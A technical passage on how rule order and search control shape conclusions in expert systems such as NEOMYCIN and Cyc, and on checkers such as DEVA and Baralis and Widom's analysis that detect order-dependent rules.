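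One of the resulting meta-rules, "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them", contains no medical terms. The medical knowledge base separately records which causes of each disease are unusual. When the program considers bacterial meningitis, it looks up the unusual causes, which are gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and Listeria, and investigates each in turn. For another disease, the same meta-rule would lead to other organisms. A doctor can check the list of unusual causes against a textbook and consider separately whether pursuing them is sensible.

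Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* gives another example. If two diagnoses the program is considering differ in some feature of the disease process, such as how far it has spread, the program asks a question that would distinguish them. By 1986, NEOMYCIN had 75 meta-rules, which its builders had grouped into 29 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis or refining it. These meta-rules determine every question the program asks and every inference it makes, rather than only sorting a list that backward chaining has already produced.

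There is also some evidence that the strategy was as general as Clancey intended. He and his colleagues turned it into a framework called HERACLES, which they used to build CASTER, a program that diagnosed faults in metal castings.

But order still mattered, now among the meta-rules. For most tasks, the interpreter goes down a list of meta-rules, executes the first one that applies, and returns to the top. It stops when none applies or when the task has met its goal. PS.ONE, the toy system with two rules, worked similarly. The meta-rule about common causes comes before the one about unusual causes, and Clancey notes that this order is "marked as strategically significant". Without the mark, a reader could not tell from the list whether its author had chosen the order or written the rules down as they came to mind. In 1986, Clancey added that a program using the meta-rules to explain its reasoning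 also needed information about how they were ordered.

The order could affect the diagnosis as well as the dialogue, because NEOMYCIN did not consider every possibility. In preliminary runs, Clancey and Letsinger found that it reached results comparable to MYCIN's while asking fewer questions. They give no figures, and they had also simplified some of the medical rules, so the comparison is weak evidence of the new strategy's effect.

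Clancey and Conrad Bock also tried to make the control more explicit by rewriting NEOMYCIN's interpreter as rules in a logic language. The program became about ten times slower, and the procedure became too obscure to read or maintain. They went back to the original interpreter and used the logic language only for the conditions of the meta-rules. Anyone who wanted to know how NEOMYCIN chose its next step therefore still had to understand some ordinary program code.

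### What the programs could learn

Davis suggested that an expert might teach a program new meta-rules during a consultation. If the program began with a plausible but unsuitable line of reasoning, the expert could object, and the correction might become a meta-rule. Davis had not yet tried this when he suggested it.

TEIRESIAS did learn about its rules in another way, by automatically building what Davis called rule models, which are statistical summaries of the typical rule on a topic. In an example from Davis and Buchanan, TEIRESIAS has built a model from six rules about areas of investment. An expert enters a new rule that recommends high technology to clients who pay tax at 50% and follow the market carefully. TEIRESIAS reports that most rules mentioning both of those factors also mention the client's investment experience. It offers to add the condition that the client has moderate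 experience, and the expert accepts.

This can catch a condition the expert forgot. But TEIRESIAS suggested the condition because similar rules had one like it, and it proposed "moderate" because the client in the current case had moderate experience. If the advice also suited very experienced clients, the new condition would wrongly exclude them. Davis and Buchanan acknowledge that the right condition may be more general. TEIRESIAS also recalculates its models after every new rule, so each suggestion an expert accepts strengthens the pattern that later suggestions are based on.

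Clancey's group built ODYSSEUS, a program that took a student's questions about a patient and listed the strategic reasons that could explain each one. For example, a student who asked about seizures might be testing for meningitis or for a growth in the brain. The group was also developing a version that would learn medical knowledge by working out which changes to NEOMYCIN's knowledge base would lead NEOMYCIN to ask the same questions. The meta-rules would stay as Clancey and his colleagues had written them.

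## How Cyc selects inference methods and when it stops searching

Davis never had a program large enough to need his meta-rules, but Cyc is well past that size. In *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases*, Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey (2016) count 21.7 million assertions in Cyc, which is its term for stored facts and rules. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus estimate that one step of reasoning from everything in the knowledge base could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, so the interpreter has to skip nearly all of them.

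In *CYC*, Copeland describes the project as the most severe test yet of the declarative paradigm, the idea that a program should hold its knowledge as statements. But program code, settings and statistics mostly determine which statements Cyc uses, and an audit of the statements doesn't cover them.

### Two levels

People read, write and query Cyc's assertions at the epistemological level, in a logical language called CycL. The heuristic level is the form in which the program stores knowledge and reasons with it. *Heuristic level*, a glossary entry from Cyc's developer, Cycorp, suggests "implementation level" as another name.

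Guha and Lenat explained the split in their 1990 midterm report on the project. People need a language with a simple, clear meaning, while a program needs special-purpose representations that it can search quickly, and no single language does both well. Lenat and Marcus write that the team at first made the mistake of assuming a single representation. It would have had to be the most expressive one, so they looked in vain for a fast, general way to reason with it.

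A part of the program called the canonicalizer translates between the levels. According to Cycorp's *Glossary*, it turns logically equivalent sentences into the same heuristic-level sentence. For example, "if A, then B" and "if not B, then not A" can both be written as "not A, or B".

The heuristic level can also hold several versions of the same knowledge. Suppose someone asks whether Austin is in the Milky Way. The assertions might link Austin to Texas, Texas to the United States, and so on through dozens of steps. Cyc works out all such chains in advance and stores the results, so it can answer with one lookup. The stored results take up space, since a chain of 24 links joins 25 places and produces 300 pairs.

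### An inference that a reader would draw

Early in the project, Cyc could not conclude "not A" from "if A, then B" and "not B", although anyone reading those two assertions would.

Cyc's first inference engine ran if-then rules like those of an expert system. Given the rule "if an animal is a fish, it has gills" and the fact that Moby has no gills, such an engine could fail to conclude, as a reader would, that Moby is not a fish. In forward chaining, the engine applies the rule only if it has the fact that Moby is a fish, which it never gets. In backward chaining, it searches for a rule that concludes "not a fish" and finds none. Extra time would not help, because the engine has nothing left to try.

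A programmer could add the reversed rule, "if an animal has no gills, it is not a fish". This rule would look redundant to an auditor, and someone tidying the knowledge base might delete it. A general theorem prover doesn't need the reversed rule. It assumes that Moby is a fish, derives that Moby has gills, and finds that this contradicts the stored fact that Moby has no gills, so it concludes that Moby is not a fish.

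The reader's inference can be wrong because nearly all of Cyc's rules are true only by default. Birds fly, for example, but penguins and some others don't, so someone who learns that Tux doesn't fly should not be very confident that Tux isn't a bird. A program that doesn't reverse a rule may therefore miss an obvious conclusion or avoid a bad one, and the assertion alone isn't enough to tell which.

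### One query through the engine

*Guiding Inference with Policy Search Reinforcement Learning* (Taylor, Matuszek and colleagues, 2007) describes three parts that manage a search: the Strategist, the Tactician and the Worker. We can follow an example query from Sharma and colleagues through them. It asks which acts of buying the computer scientist John McCarthy performed.

1. The canonicalizer puts the query into heuristic-level form. It has two parts: McCarthy performed X, and X is an act of buying.
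2. The Strategist chooses a Tactician and keeps track of limits on time and memory.
3. The Worker records the query as a "problem" and lists the available tactics. A tactic is one unit of work, such as splitting a query or looking up a fact. One tactic here would find everything McCarthy did, and another would list every act of buying in the knowledge base.
4. The Tactician chooses. Cyc's standard one, the Balanced Tactician, usually prefers tactics that it expects to return few results, so it starts with McCarthy.
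5. The Worker executes the tactic and finds two events, McCarthy buying a book and McCarthy writing a paper. This creates two smaller problems, whether each event is an act of buying.
6. The Worker confirms the first and passes the proof back to the original query, which now has an answer. It finds no support for the second.

Heuristic-level modules do the actual reasoning in steps 5 and 6. A module is a piece of inference code that handles one kind of question quickly. Some modules are very general, and some work with only one relation.

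The Tactician scores each tactic by its type, its expected number of results, and its estimated chance of finding all the true answers. It also has what the programmers call "Magic Wand" tactics, which almost always fail but take so little time that they are worth trying.

Every step in the example simplifies the query, which Cycorp calls removal. If removal isn't enough, the engine can apply a rule, which replaces the problem with the rule's conditions. This is called transformation, and the new problem may be harder than the old one. Transformation lets Cyc answer more difficult queries but greatly enlarges the search, so users can switch it on or off. Two people could ask the same question of the same knowledge base and get different results because only one of them had turned transformation on.

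Some of Cyc's control over inference is written as assertions. A statement called a pragma can specify what must be true before the engine may use a particular rule. Like Davis's meta-rules, a pragma concerns how rules are used, but it is attached to a single rule rather than selecting rules by their content. Other choices are made in code. Taylor and colleagues note that the engine discards many tactics before they reach the Tactician.

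### More modules and no general theorem prover

Cyc has relied more and more on specialised modules:

| Year | Specialised modules | Assertions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 20 | not given | Lenat and Marcus |
| 2004 | hundreds | over 2.5 million | Siegel and colleagues |
| 2007 | about a thousand | millions | Taylor and colleagues |
| 2023 | over 1,100 | tens of millions | Lenat and Marcus |

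The 2004 figures come from *The Cyc System* (Siegel, Goolsbey and colleagues, 2004). The sources use different names for these components, including modules, reasoners and inference engines, so their counts may not all cover the same things. Even so, most of the growth in the number of modules seems to have happened by 2007, while the knowledge base kept growing for years afterwards.

Programmers often added a module when Cyc gave the right answers too slowly. They showed Cyc's chain of reasoning to experts who could do the task quickly and asked how they avoided such long-winded reasoning. In one chemistry application, this led to a special notation for chemical equations and an algorithm for balancing them. These made Cyc faster, but they also put part of the chemists' expertise into code, so someone who read every assertion about chemistry would not find the algorithm.

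In 2004, Cyc also had a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any problem but was so slow that it was the last resort. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat says the team had "quietly turned the general theorem prover off" about a decade earlier. More than a million queries in a row had called on it, and all had timed out. He reports that the only effect of turning it off was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

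This is good evidence that users lost nothing at the time limits they were using, but weaker evidence that they would have lost nothing at longer ones. Given enough time, the prover might have solved a problem that suited none of the modules, and once it was no longer available, Cyc had no fallback for such problems.

The change altered what Cyc could in principle conclude, without anyone having to edit an assertion. It did not remove ordinary rule chaining, since the experiments that Sharma and colleagues published in 2016 still work backwards through rules.

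### How a search ends

A Cyc search can end because it has found what the user wanted, has nothing left to try, or has reached a limit. Cycorp's *Inference parameter* mentions limits on time, depth and the number of answers.

A time limit makes the result depend on search order, because the engine may spend all its time on unproductive paths. Sharma and colleagues give an example involving the smaller events that make up a birthday party. One of Cyc's rules concludes that one event is part of another if the first involves a chemical object becoming excited and the second involves the absorption of photons. A birthday party is an event, so the rule formally applies, and the engine may start to reason about photons. The rule is correct, and an auditor who knew some physics would approve it, but it can still use up time the engine needed for more relevant rules, such as one about cake.

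A depth limit restricts the number of steps in a chain of reasoning. If a proof needs four rules in a row and the limit is three, the engine can't complete it, whatever order it tries the rules in. A module that handles two of the steps at once could let the engine reach the same conclusion within the limit. If the number of answers is limited, the order in which the engine tries rules determines which answers the user sees.

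The engine keeps its intermediate results, so a user can extend a search without restarting it. A query that has no answer after five minutes may have one after ten. In 2004, Cyc also had a component called the Experience Based Tactician, which learned from past searches which paths were productive. A query that failed under a tight time limit could therefore succeed later under the same limit, simply because Cyc had answered other queries in between.

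Lenat and Marcus stress the difference between failing to prove a statement and proving it false. Under negation as failure, Prolog treats a statement as false when it cannot prove it, whereas a Cyc query that runs out of time is only unanswered. The person or program that receives the result may still treat "no answer" as "no".

Some of Cyc's rules draw conclusions from the absence of information. To avoid storing about a hundred million statements such as "no moose is a mouse", Cyc's developers imported the standard classification of living things and added a rule that two groups have no members in common unless a chain of links makes one a subgroup of the other. If checking for a chain required a long search, Cyc could hit a time limit and wrongly conclude that two overlapping groups were separate. But a heuristic-level module uses chains stored in advance to tell in one step whether one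 exists, which makes the conclusion safer as well as faster. The module cannot correct for a link that someone forgot to enter.

The order in which people enter facts can matter too. Cyc applies some rules forwards, as soon as their conditions become true. Normally, adding a fact that matches any condition triggers the rule, but Cycorp also describes "non-trigger" conditions, which do not. If a rule has one condition of each kind, it fires and stores its conclusion only if the fact for the trigger condition arrives last. Otherwise, Cyc might still reach the conclusion later by working backwards from a query.

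### Arguments for and against

Because its rules have exceptions, Cyc often finds support for conflicting answers. It collects the arguments it can find for and against each answer, then uses meta-level rules to choose between them. One such rule ranks specific arguments above general ones.

Lenat and Marcus illustrate this with Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. They suppose that most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but that most people in Vitoria speak mainly Basque. Few people in the world speak Basque, which is a weak argument that Fred doesn't. The argument based on where he lives is the most specific, so Cyc concludes that Fred speaks Basque.

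That answer assumes that Cyc found the argument from Vitoria. Suppose a time limit ends the search early:

| Arguments found before the search ends | Conclusion about Fred's main language at home |
|---|---|
| Most Spaniards speak Spanish | Spanish |
| Few people speak Basque | not Basque |
| Most Spaniards speak Spanish; most people in Vitoria speak Basque | Basque |
| All three | Basque |

When rules can only add conclusions, stopping a search early can only lose conclusions, but with default rules it can also leave in place a conclusion that a longer search would have overturned. For example, Cyc could conclude "Fred speaks Spanish" from a good argument, with every assertion approved by an auditor, because it stopped before finding a better argument against that conclusion.

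Contradictions can also end part of a search. Cyc divides its assertions into contexts, called microtheories, which must each be internally consistent but may contradict one another. For example, Cyc can name several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* and deny that there are any in the real world. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* explains that as reasoning moves into more distant contexts, it eventually runs into contradictions, and Cyc then stops searching in that direction.

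### Experiments that changed only the search

Three groups of experiments, all involving Cycorp staff, show how much the order of search matters in practice. In each, the researchers kept the knowledge base the same and changed how the engine chose its next step.

Taylor and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a replacement for the Balanced Tactician, which Cycorp's programmers had tuned by hand for years. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error in response to a score. They started with 100 sets of small neural networks that rated tactics, tested each set on 382 queries, and bred new sets from the best ones. A set lost one point for every tactic it used and 10,000 for every query it missed that the Balanced Tactician had answered. Without the larger penalty, a set could have scored well by ending its searches early.

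The best networks from the first generation took an average of 2,013 seconds of computing time on 381 new queries, and the best from the twentieth took 1,356. The Balanced Tactician took 1,271 seconds, but it had the advantage of being built into the engine, while the networks ran as a separate program.

The researchers then built the trained Tactician into Cyc and compared it with the old one on 1,648 queries. The new Tactician's median time to first answer was half the old one's, but its mean time was about 30% longer because it did badly on a few very long searches. Much of the improvement came from one choice near the start of the search, where the new Tactician tended to choose a method that produced the first few answers quickly, while the old one tended to choose a method that took longer to start but finished sooner.

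The Balanced Tactician answered 13 queries that the new Tactician missed, and missed 9 that the new one answered. So the choice of Tactician determined whether Cyc found an answer for 22 queries, or 1.3%. That share is small, but the conditions were relatively easy because the researchers had switched off transformation, which prevented the much larger search that applying rules involves.

Sharma and colleagues allowed transformation and chose difficult queries, many of which Cycorp's staff had written for real projects. They tried two ways of improving the order of search, one of which was to learn where each rule had worked before. For example, Cyc has a rule that anything located in a subdivision of a territory is also located in the territory. The rule had succeeded with places such as Minneapolis and Anaheim, but the engine would also try it on a question about what a leaf cell contains,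 even though a cell is not a territory. The new method delays such attempts but does not forbid them.

The other method used statistics from 2.5 million points in earlier searches to predict how many answers each line of search would produce. In one of the clearest patterns, problems with a single condition left to prove succeeded 94% of the time, compared with less than 1% for problems with two.

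The baseline was the ordering that Cycorp had developed over 31 years. Each query had a limit of five minutes:

| Subject | Queries | Answered, old order | Answered, both new methods | Hours, old order | Hours, both new methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 307 | 48% | 99% | 13.7 | 0.8 |
| Biology | 1,705 | 64% | 96% | 55.0 | 4.0 |
| Other, including common sense | 1,736 | 26% | 92% | 100.8 | 6.8 |

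In the last group, the old order left 74% of the queries unanswered, and the new methods cut this to 8%. So in about nine out of ten of the original failures, the answer followed from assertions already in the knowledge base, but the engine had not reached it in five minutes.

Sharma and Goolsbey (2019), in *Simulation-Based Approach to Efficient Commonsense Reasoning in Very Large Knowledge Bases*, tried a technique better known from programs that play Go. The computer runs hundreds of thousands of trial searches and records how many answers each step leads to. During these trials, it favours the step with the highest value of

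Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average number of answers that followed when the program took step a in situation s. N(s) is how many times the program has been in s, and N(s, a) is how many times it has taken a there. The second term is a bonus that is larger for steps the program has tried less often. After 100 visits to a situation, using natural logarithms, a step taken 4 times gets a bonus of about 1.07c, while one taken 64 times gets about 0.27c. A larger c makes the program explore more.

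The researchers divided 1,022 difficult queries into four groups and tested on each group after training on the other three. The limit was ten minutes per query:

| Queries | Answered, existing order | Answered, learned order | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 266 | 46% | 92% | 7.1 times |
| 254 | 66% | 94% | 5.4 times |
| 261 | 76% | 94% | 4.1 times |
| 241 | 82% | 94% | 3.3 times |

These are the best results from several values of c and several amounts of training, so they probably overstate performance a little. The existing order already included the methods from 2016 but still missed 54% of the queries in one group, which suggests that the percentages depend heavily on which queries the researchers picked.

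Almost all of the gain came from 327 queries that had previously taken more than 500 seconds. The 597 easiest queries ran slightly faster, but the number answered did not change. Among 50 queries that had taken between 101 and 200 seconds, the number answered fell by 2%, presumably because Cyc failed to answer one query it had answered before. Even an ordering that was much better overall could prevent Cyc from reaching a conclusion it had previously reached.

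### What a step in a Cyc proof may contain

When Cyc answers a query, it can show a justification, which is a list of the supports for the answer. Some supports are assertions, and Cyc can report who entered them and when. Others are heuristic-level supports, which Cycorp's *HL support* describes as packages of justifications that are "either impractical or impossible to manifest". One may represent thousands or millions of justifications.

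Numbers of that size arise easily. Suppose an animal belongs to a category with two parent categories, both of which belong to the same grandparent. There are then two routes from the category to the grandparent. If the pattern repeats 20 times, just 80 assertions create 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, routes to the top category. Each route is a separate justification for the claim that the animal belongs to the top category, but any one of them would be enough to check it.

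In a case like this, the package saves the reader trouble and hides nothing important. Cycorp guarantees that some heuristic-level supports can be traced back to assertions alone. Others represent reasoning carried out in code. If Cyc solved a quadratic equation, the reader could check the solution by substituting it into the equation. A step in which the code searched a large structure and reported that something was absent would be harder to check, because the reader would have to repeat the search or trust the module.

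Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc produces a complete, auditable trace of every argument, with the source of each fact and rule. Cycorp's own description of heuristic-level supports qualifies the word "complete", because a trace can name every step even when some steps refer to code that the reader cannot see.

Outsiders have only partial access to that code. Cycorp (2021) publicly describes heuristic-level modules in one sentence and reserves further material for employees. Its public entries on the inference engine and the Tactician are similarly restricted. In 2007, researchers could get a version called ResearchCyc for free, which made the experiments by Taylor and colleagues possible. The published papers explain in detail the new ways of ordering a search, but Sharma and colleagues do not describe the older heuristics that formed their baseline and still contributed to every score.

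### The defence of step-by-step arguments

Lenat and Marcus defend Cyc's kind of reasoning as a basis for trustworthy AI. They compare it with the large language models of 2023, which could generate fluent falsehoods and fake references to support them. Cyc's conclusions come with reasons that a person can dispute one at a time.

In the main example, Cyc infers that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The argument is roughly this. A daughter is a child, and people love their children. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and someone who sees an event knows what happened and who did it. People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and happy people smile. A reader who disagrees, perhaps because some people cry on such occasions, can identify the exact step they reject.

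Such arguments can also lead to new evidence. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc tried to explain statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. For one link, it found a chain of about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis. The chain implied that the patient should also have slightly raised levels of a form of vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patient database. A testable prediction is an advantage over a bare correlation, but the paper doesn't report how many of Cyc's explanations passed such checks.

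A valid argument whose premises are only usually true does not show that its conclusion is probably true. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held in 99% of cases and the exceptions were independent, all hundred steps would hold only about 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of default rules can lead to errors, and suggest using language models and Cyc to check each other.

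A missing argument is much harder to interpret. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug is dangerous for a patient, and Cyc finds no argument that it is. There may be no danger, but it's also possible that the search reached its time limit, transformation was off, or the relevant rule was in a context that the query didn't include. Cycorp's inference browser shows which rules and contexts a search used, even when the search failed, so someone who knows Cyc well could use it to rule out some of these explanations. The doctor would need to know at least whether the engine had tried all its options or had stopped because of the time limit.

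## Checking a rule base for dependence on order

Cycorp's staff measured the effect of search order by running thousands of queries. The builder of a smaller system can often find problems before running the rules, using a program that reads them and reports suspicious ones.

### Checkers that read only the rules

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe wrote an early checker of this kind at Stanford in 1982, for the rules of ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors on cancer treatment. As Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, describe it, the checker gathered all the rules that set the same item in the same context. It then made a table with a row for each rule and a column for each fact. Here is such a table for a simplified set of loan rules:

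| Rule | Credit history | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | any | approve |
| 2 | clean | high | approve |
| 3 | any | low | refer |
| 4 | bad | low | refuse |

The checker looked for four kinds of fault:

- Redundant rules have the same conditions and the same decision. This table has none.
- A subsumed rule adds conditions to another rule but reaches the same decision. Rule 2 adds a high income to rule 1, which would approve the loan anyway.
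- Conflicting rules reach different decisions although one has all the conditions of the other. Rule 4 applies only where rule 3 also applies, but it refuses the loan and rule 3 refers it.
- A missing rule leaves a combination of facts uncovered. No rule here covers a bad history with a high income.

A computer can quickly compare rules in pairs, since a table of 500 rules has only 124,750 pairs. Looking for missing rules is harder, because 20 yes-or-no facts allow more than a million combinations. ONCOCIN's rules were divided into contexts, which kept each table small. But Preece and his colleagues had two knowledge bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90% of the rules set the same item, so one table would have had to hold nearly all the rules.

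Preece and colleagues report that the checker found a number of anomalies in ONCOCIN's rules, but give no count. They prefer the word "anomaly" to "error" because a strange-looking rule may be deliberate. Some programmers write a specific rule and a general one, and rely on the interpreter to try the specific rule first and fall back on the general one. Preece and colleagues think a checker should still warn about such a pair, because the order may be an unstated assumption that fails when someone moves the rules to another interpreter.

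Later checkers followed chains of rules as well as single pairs. Lockheed Missiles & Space Company's *Validation of Knowledge Based Systems* (1991) described DEVA, a set of checking programs built for the US Department of Defense. Lockheed's engineers tried some of the programs on a NASA expert system for diagnosing faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a jetpack for astronauts. They first translated its 104 CLIPS rules into 357 simpler ones. The programs found 4 redundant CLIPS rules, 9 predicates that the expert system could never establish, and "many" rules that could never fire. These findings come from one small system, and none concerns the order in which the rules run. The engineers don't say how many of the findings were real mistakes.

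### A pair that the table misses

An applicant with a clean history and a low income matches both rule 1 and rule 3. If the bank acts on the first decision the program reaches, rule order determines whether the applicant gets a loan or an appointment with a loan officer. The 1982 checker would not have reported the pair, because neither rule has all the conditions of the other. A banker reading the rules separately could easily approve both.

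Preece and his colleagues define conflict more broadly, saying that a rule base has a conflict if some possible set of inputs leads to conclusions that an expert has declared incompatible. A checker using this definition would report rules 1 and 3 if an expert had declared that the bank can't both approve and refer the same application. But experts don't list all such combinations in advance, and often notice that one is missing only when they see a checker's results.

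Tests for absence cause a different problem, because a checker has to make an assumption about how the interpreter treats them. KB-Reducer, a program from AT&T Bell Laboratories, works out which inputs lead to each conclusion, tracing back through as many rules as necessary. It assumes that the interpreter doesn't choose among matching rules and that conclusions, once drawn, stay true. In the warehouse example, Rule 1 blocks the firm's account when there is an order, and Rule 2 ships the goods if there is an order and the account is not blocked. KB-Reducer would treat the account as blocked whenever there is an order, so Rule 2 would need both an order and no order. It would therefore report that Rule 2 can never fire, although in OPS5 Rule 2 fires first.

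The report would still be useful, because a programmer who read that the shipping rule "can never fire" and then saw it fire would have found the dependence on order. But a programmer who trusted the report might delete the rule as dead code, or leave it in place, believing it harmless.

### Two rules that commute

Database researchers took execution order more seriously. An active database runs rules automatically when its contents change. *An overview of production rules in database systems* (Hanson and Widom, 1993) lists uses for these rules, such as enforcing constraints on the data and keeping derived data up to date.

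In 1992, Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein published a way to analyse such rules for termination, confluence and observable determinism. Observable determinism concerns what the outside world can see, such as the messages that rules send, which may differ even if the final data are the same. In *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems* (1994), Baralis and Widom gave a more precise method for analysing termination and confluence. They wrote that they knew of little such work on traditional expert systems like those written in OPS5.

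Three of their examples are rules about bank accounts:

- bad-account: if an account has a balance below 500 and an interest rate above 0%, set the rate to 0%.
- raise-rate: if an account's rate is above 1% and below 2%, raise it to 2%.
- SF-bonus: when more than 1,000 customers live in San Francisco, add one percentage point to the rate of every San Francisco customer's account that has a balance above 5,000 and a rate below 3%.

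Two rules commute if running one and then the other always has the same effect as running them in the opposite order. The method establishes this by checking that neither rule can make the other's condition true or false, and that neither can change what the other's action does. If every pair of rules commutes, the whole set is confluent, because one run can be turned into another by repeatedly swapping neighbouring steps, and no swap changes the result.

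The test correctly flags raise-rate and SF-bonus. Suppose a San Francisco customer has 6,000 in an account at 1.5%. If raise-rate runs first, the rate goes to 2%, and SF-bonus then raises it to 3%. If SF-bonus runs first, the rate goes to 2.5% and stays there, because it is now too high for raise-rate to apply. Each rule is a sensible banking policy, but the customer's interest rate depends on which one the database happens to run first.

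### Why the test raises false alarms

The 1992 method compared rules only superficially. Because bad-account and SF-bonus both read and change interest rates, it could not rule out a conflict. Baralis and Widom's method also takes into account which accounts each rule affects. Combining the two rules' conditions shows that an account would need a balance both below 500 and above 5,000 for both rules to affect it. No account can meet both conditions, so the rules commute.

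The newer method still gives a false alarm for bad-account and raise-rate. Suppose an account has a balance of 300 and a rate of 1.5%. If bad-account runs first, the rate falls to 0% and raise-rate no longer applies. If raise-rate runs first, the rate rises to 2%, and bad-account then lowers it to 0%. The final rate is 0% either way, but the method flags the pair because one rule can stop the other from applying.

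| Pair of rules | 1992 method | 1994 method | Can the final rate differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad-account and SF-bonus | warning | no warning | no |
| bad-account and raise-rate | warning | warning | no |
| raise-rate and SF-bonus | warning | warning | yes |

The second pair is confluent by Newman's lemma. Baralis and Widom show that these two rules always terminate. They draw an arrow from one rule to another if the first can supply new data that satisfies the second, and if the arrows form no cycle, the rules cannot run forever. Here an arrow leads from raise-rate to bad-account, but none leads back, because a rate of 0% is not between 1% and 2%. The two possible first steps also lead to the same final rate, so the pair is locally confluent and, because it terminates, confluent. The pairwise test is stricter than confluence because it requires the two orders to give the same result before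 any further rule runs.

Some false alarms are unavoidable because no program can decide in every case whether a set of database conditions contradicts itself. The checker therefore has to warn whenever it cannot find a contradiction. It also ignores priorities. If a bank always runs raise-rate before SF-bonus, the customer always gets 3%, but the checker still reports the pair. That warning is useful because the result depends on a priority that someone could later change without editing either rule.

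Baralis and Widom meant the warnings to guide programmers, and their method identifies the rules responsible for each warning. They developed the analysis further in *An algebraic approach to static analysis of active database rules* (2000).

### Overlaps in Constraint Handling Rules

Baralis and Widom's rules act on all matching records at once, so each rule always commutes with itself. But a rule that handles one match at a time can conflict with itself, as in the earlier example of two patients and one free bed. An automatic confluence test for Constraint Handling Rules can find such conflicts.

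Suppose the program has a single rule: if a patient is waiting and a bed is free, replace those two facts with the fact that the patient has the bed. The test looks for the smallest states in which two applications of rules would use up the same fact. One such state has Ann waiting, Bob waiting and one free bed. Applying the rule to either patient leaves the other waiting. No rule can change either result, so the two results stay different and the program is not confluent.

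Checking small states is enough because rules in the basic form of this language cannot test whether a fact is absent. Adding patients or beds to a state therefore does not prevent a rule from applying, and the steps that bring two results together in a small state also do so in a larger one. The number of overlaps to check is finite, and by Newman's lemma, a program that terminates is confluent if the results meet for every overlap. Termination needs a separate proof, and no general method can decide it for every program.

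This test is exact for terminating programs, but it can still report problems in situations that never arise. If a hospital's admissions desk enters one patient at a time and waits for a bed before entering the next, Ann and Bob will never be waiting together. Christiansen and Kirkeby's list-building program had the same problem, since it was safe only if memory never held more than one list. The person checking the program has to know which starting states are possible, and may have to write them down for the first time.

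Gall and Frühwirth's 2017 test for ACT-R models of human thinking uses the same approach. Chona and Ritter's *Scaper* (2025), from a conference on cognitive modelling, is a static code analyser for production-system architectures. It examines a model's code without running it.

### Stating the intended order

The tests so far look for any effect of order. A programmer who wants rules to run in a particular order needs a different check, which is whether the rules guarantee that order. DEVA's control checker does this for four kinds of requirement:

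| Requirement | What DEVA looks for |
|---|---|
| Rules in group A must run before rules in group B | a way for a rule in B to fire without help from A |
| If a rule in A fires, the rules in B must be able to fire | a case in which A's rule fires but one of B's cannot |
| If a rule in A fires, the rules in B must not fire | a case in which both can fire |
| The rules in a group must not fire in some stated situation | a way for one of them to fire anyway |

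The programmer can pick out rules by name or by what they mention, much as Davis's meta-rules did. DEVA then works backwards from a rule's conditions to inputs that would let the rule fire, and shows those inputs to the programmer as a counterexample. It searches only to a depth the programmer sets, so it can miss violations that need a longer chain.

For the ticket rules that charged students twice, the programmer would specify that the full-fare rule must not fire after the half-fare rule has. DEVA would assume a student's order and the result of the half-fare rule, then check whether the full-fare rule could still fire. Since nothing in the full-fare rule prevents this, DEVA would report the violation, and the programmer would not need to think of testing a student's order.

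DEVA's control checks do not assume any particular conflict resolution strategy, so they would have produced many warnings for R1, the program that became XCON. R1's exit rules, which closed each context, fired last only because OPS4 chose more specific rules over more general ones. DEVA would report that each exit rule could fire too early, which is true if the rules are moved to another interpreter but false of R1 as it ran.

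DEVA also checks for what Lockheed Missiles & Space Company calls interference between the conditions of one rule. Suppose one rule in a hospital program admits a patient if a bed is free and the patient has consented. A second rule records consent when the patient signs a form, and also reserves the bed by deleting the fact that it is free. If a backward-chaining interpreter checks the bed first, it finds the bed free, uses the second rule to establish consent, and admits the patient without checking the bed again. With the conditions in the opposite order, the interpreter establishes consent first, finds no free bed and refuses admission.

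DEVA detects this by retesting the conditions it has already satisfied. To save time, it checks only the side effects of rules used in the proof, so it would probably miss the warehouse problem. The shipping rule needs an order and no block on the account, and the blocking rule runs on the same order but doesn't help establish either condition.

Lockheed's engineers could not test DEVA on the military programs they had built it for, because those projects had stopped using rules written in KEE, the expert-system software that DEVA was designed to check. They used their own test systems and artificial rule bases of about 1,000 rules instead. Such tests can show that a checker is fast enough, but not how many control faults it would find in practice.

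### Running the same cases in different orders

When a rule base is too complicated to analyse, a tester can run the same cases several times and change only the control. What to change depends on the interpreter:

- In Prolog, the tester can shuffle clauses and goals, but should expect changes wherever a cut relies on their order.
- In MYCIN, the tester can renumber the rules and reorder their conditions.
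- In OPS5, where the order of the rules in the file should not matter, the tester can enter the facts in a different order or switch from LEX to MEA.
- In Cyc, the tester can vary the time limit and turn transformation (the use of rules in a backward search) on or off. Each run should start from the same state, because earlier queries may have changed how Cyc searches.

For a small example, suppose a simple interpreter goes through the three bank rules from the top and runs the first one that would change the account. After each change it starts again from the top, and SF-bonus can run only once. Three rules have six possible orders. The tester tries four accounts, all belonging to San Francisco customers, and then repeats the runs with a limit of one change:

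| Balance | Starting rate | Final rate in the six orders | Rate if the run stops after one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.5% | 0% in all six | 0% or 2%, depending on order |
| 6,000 | 1.5% | 3% in three, 2.5% in three | 2% or 2.5%, depending on order |
| 6,000 | 0.5% | 2% in all six | 1.5% in all six |
| 6,000 | 2.5% | 3.5% in all six | 3.5% in all six |

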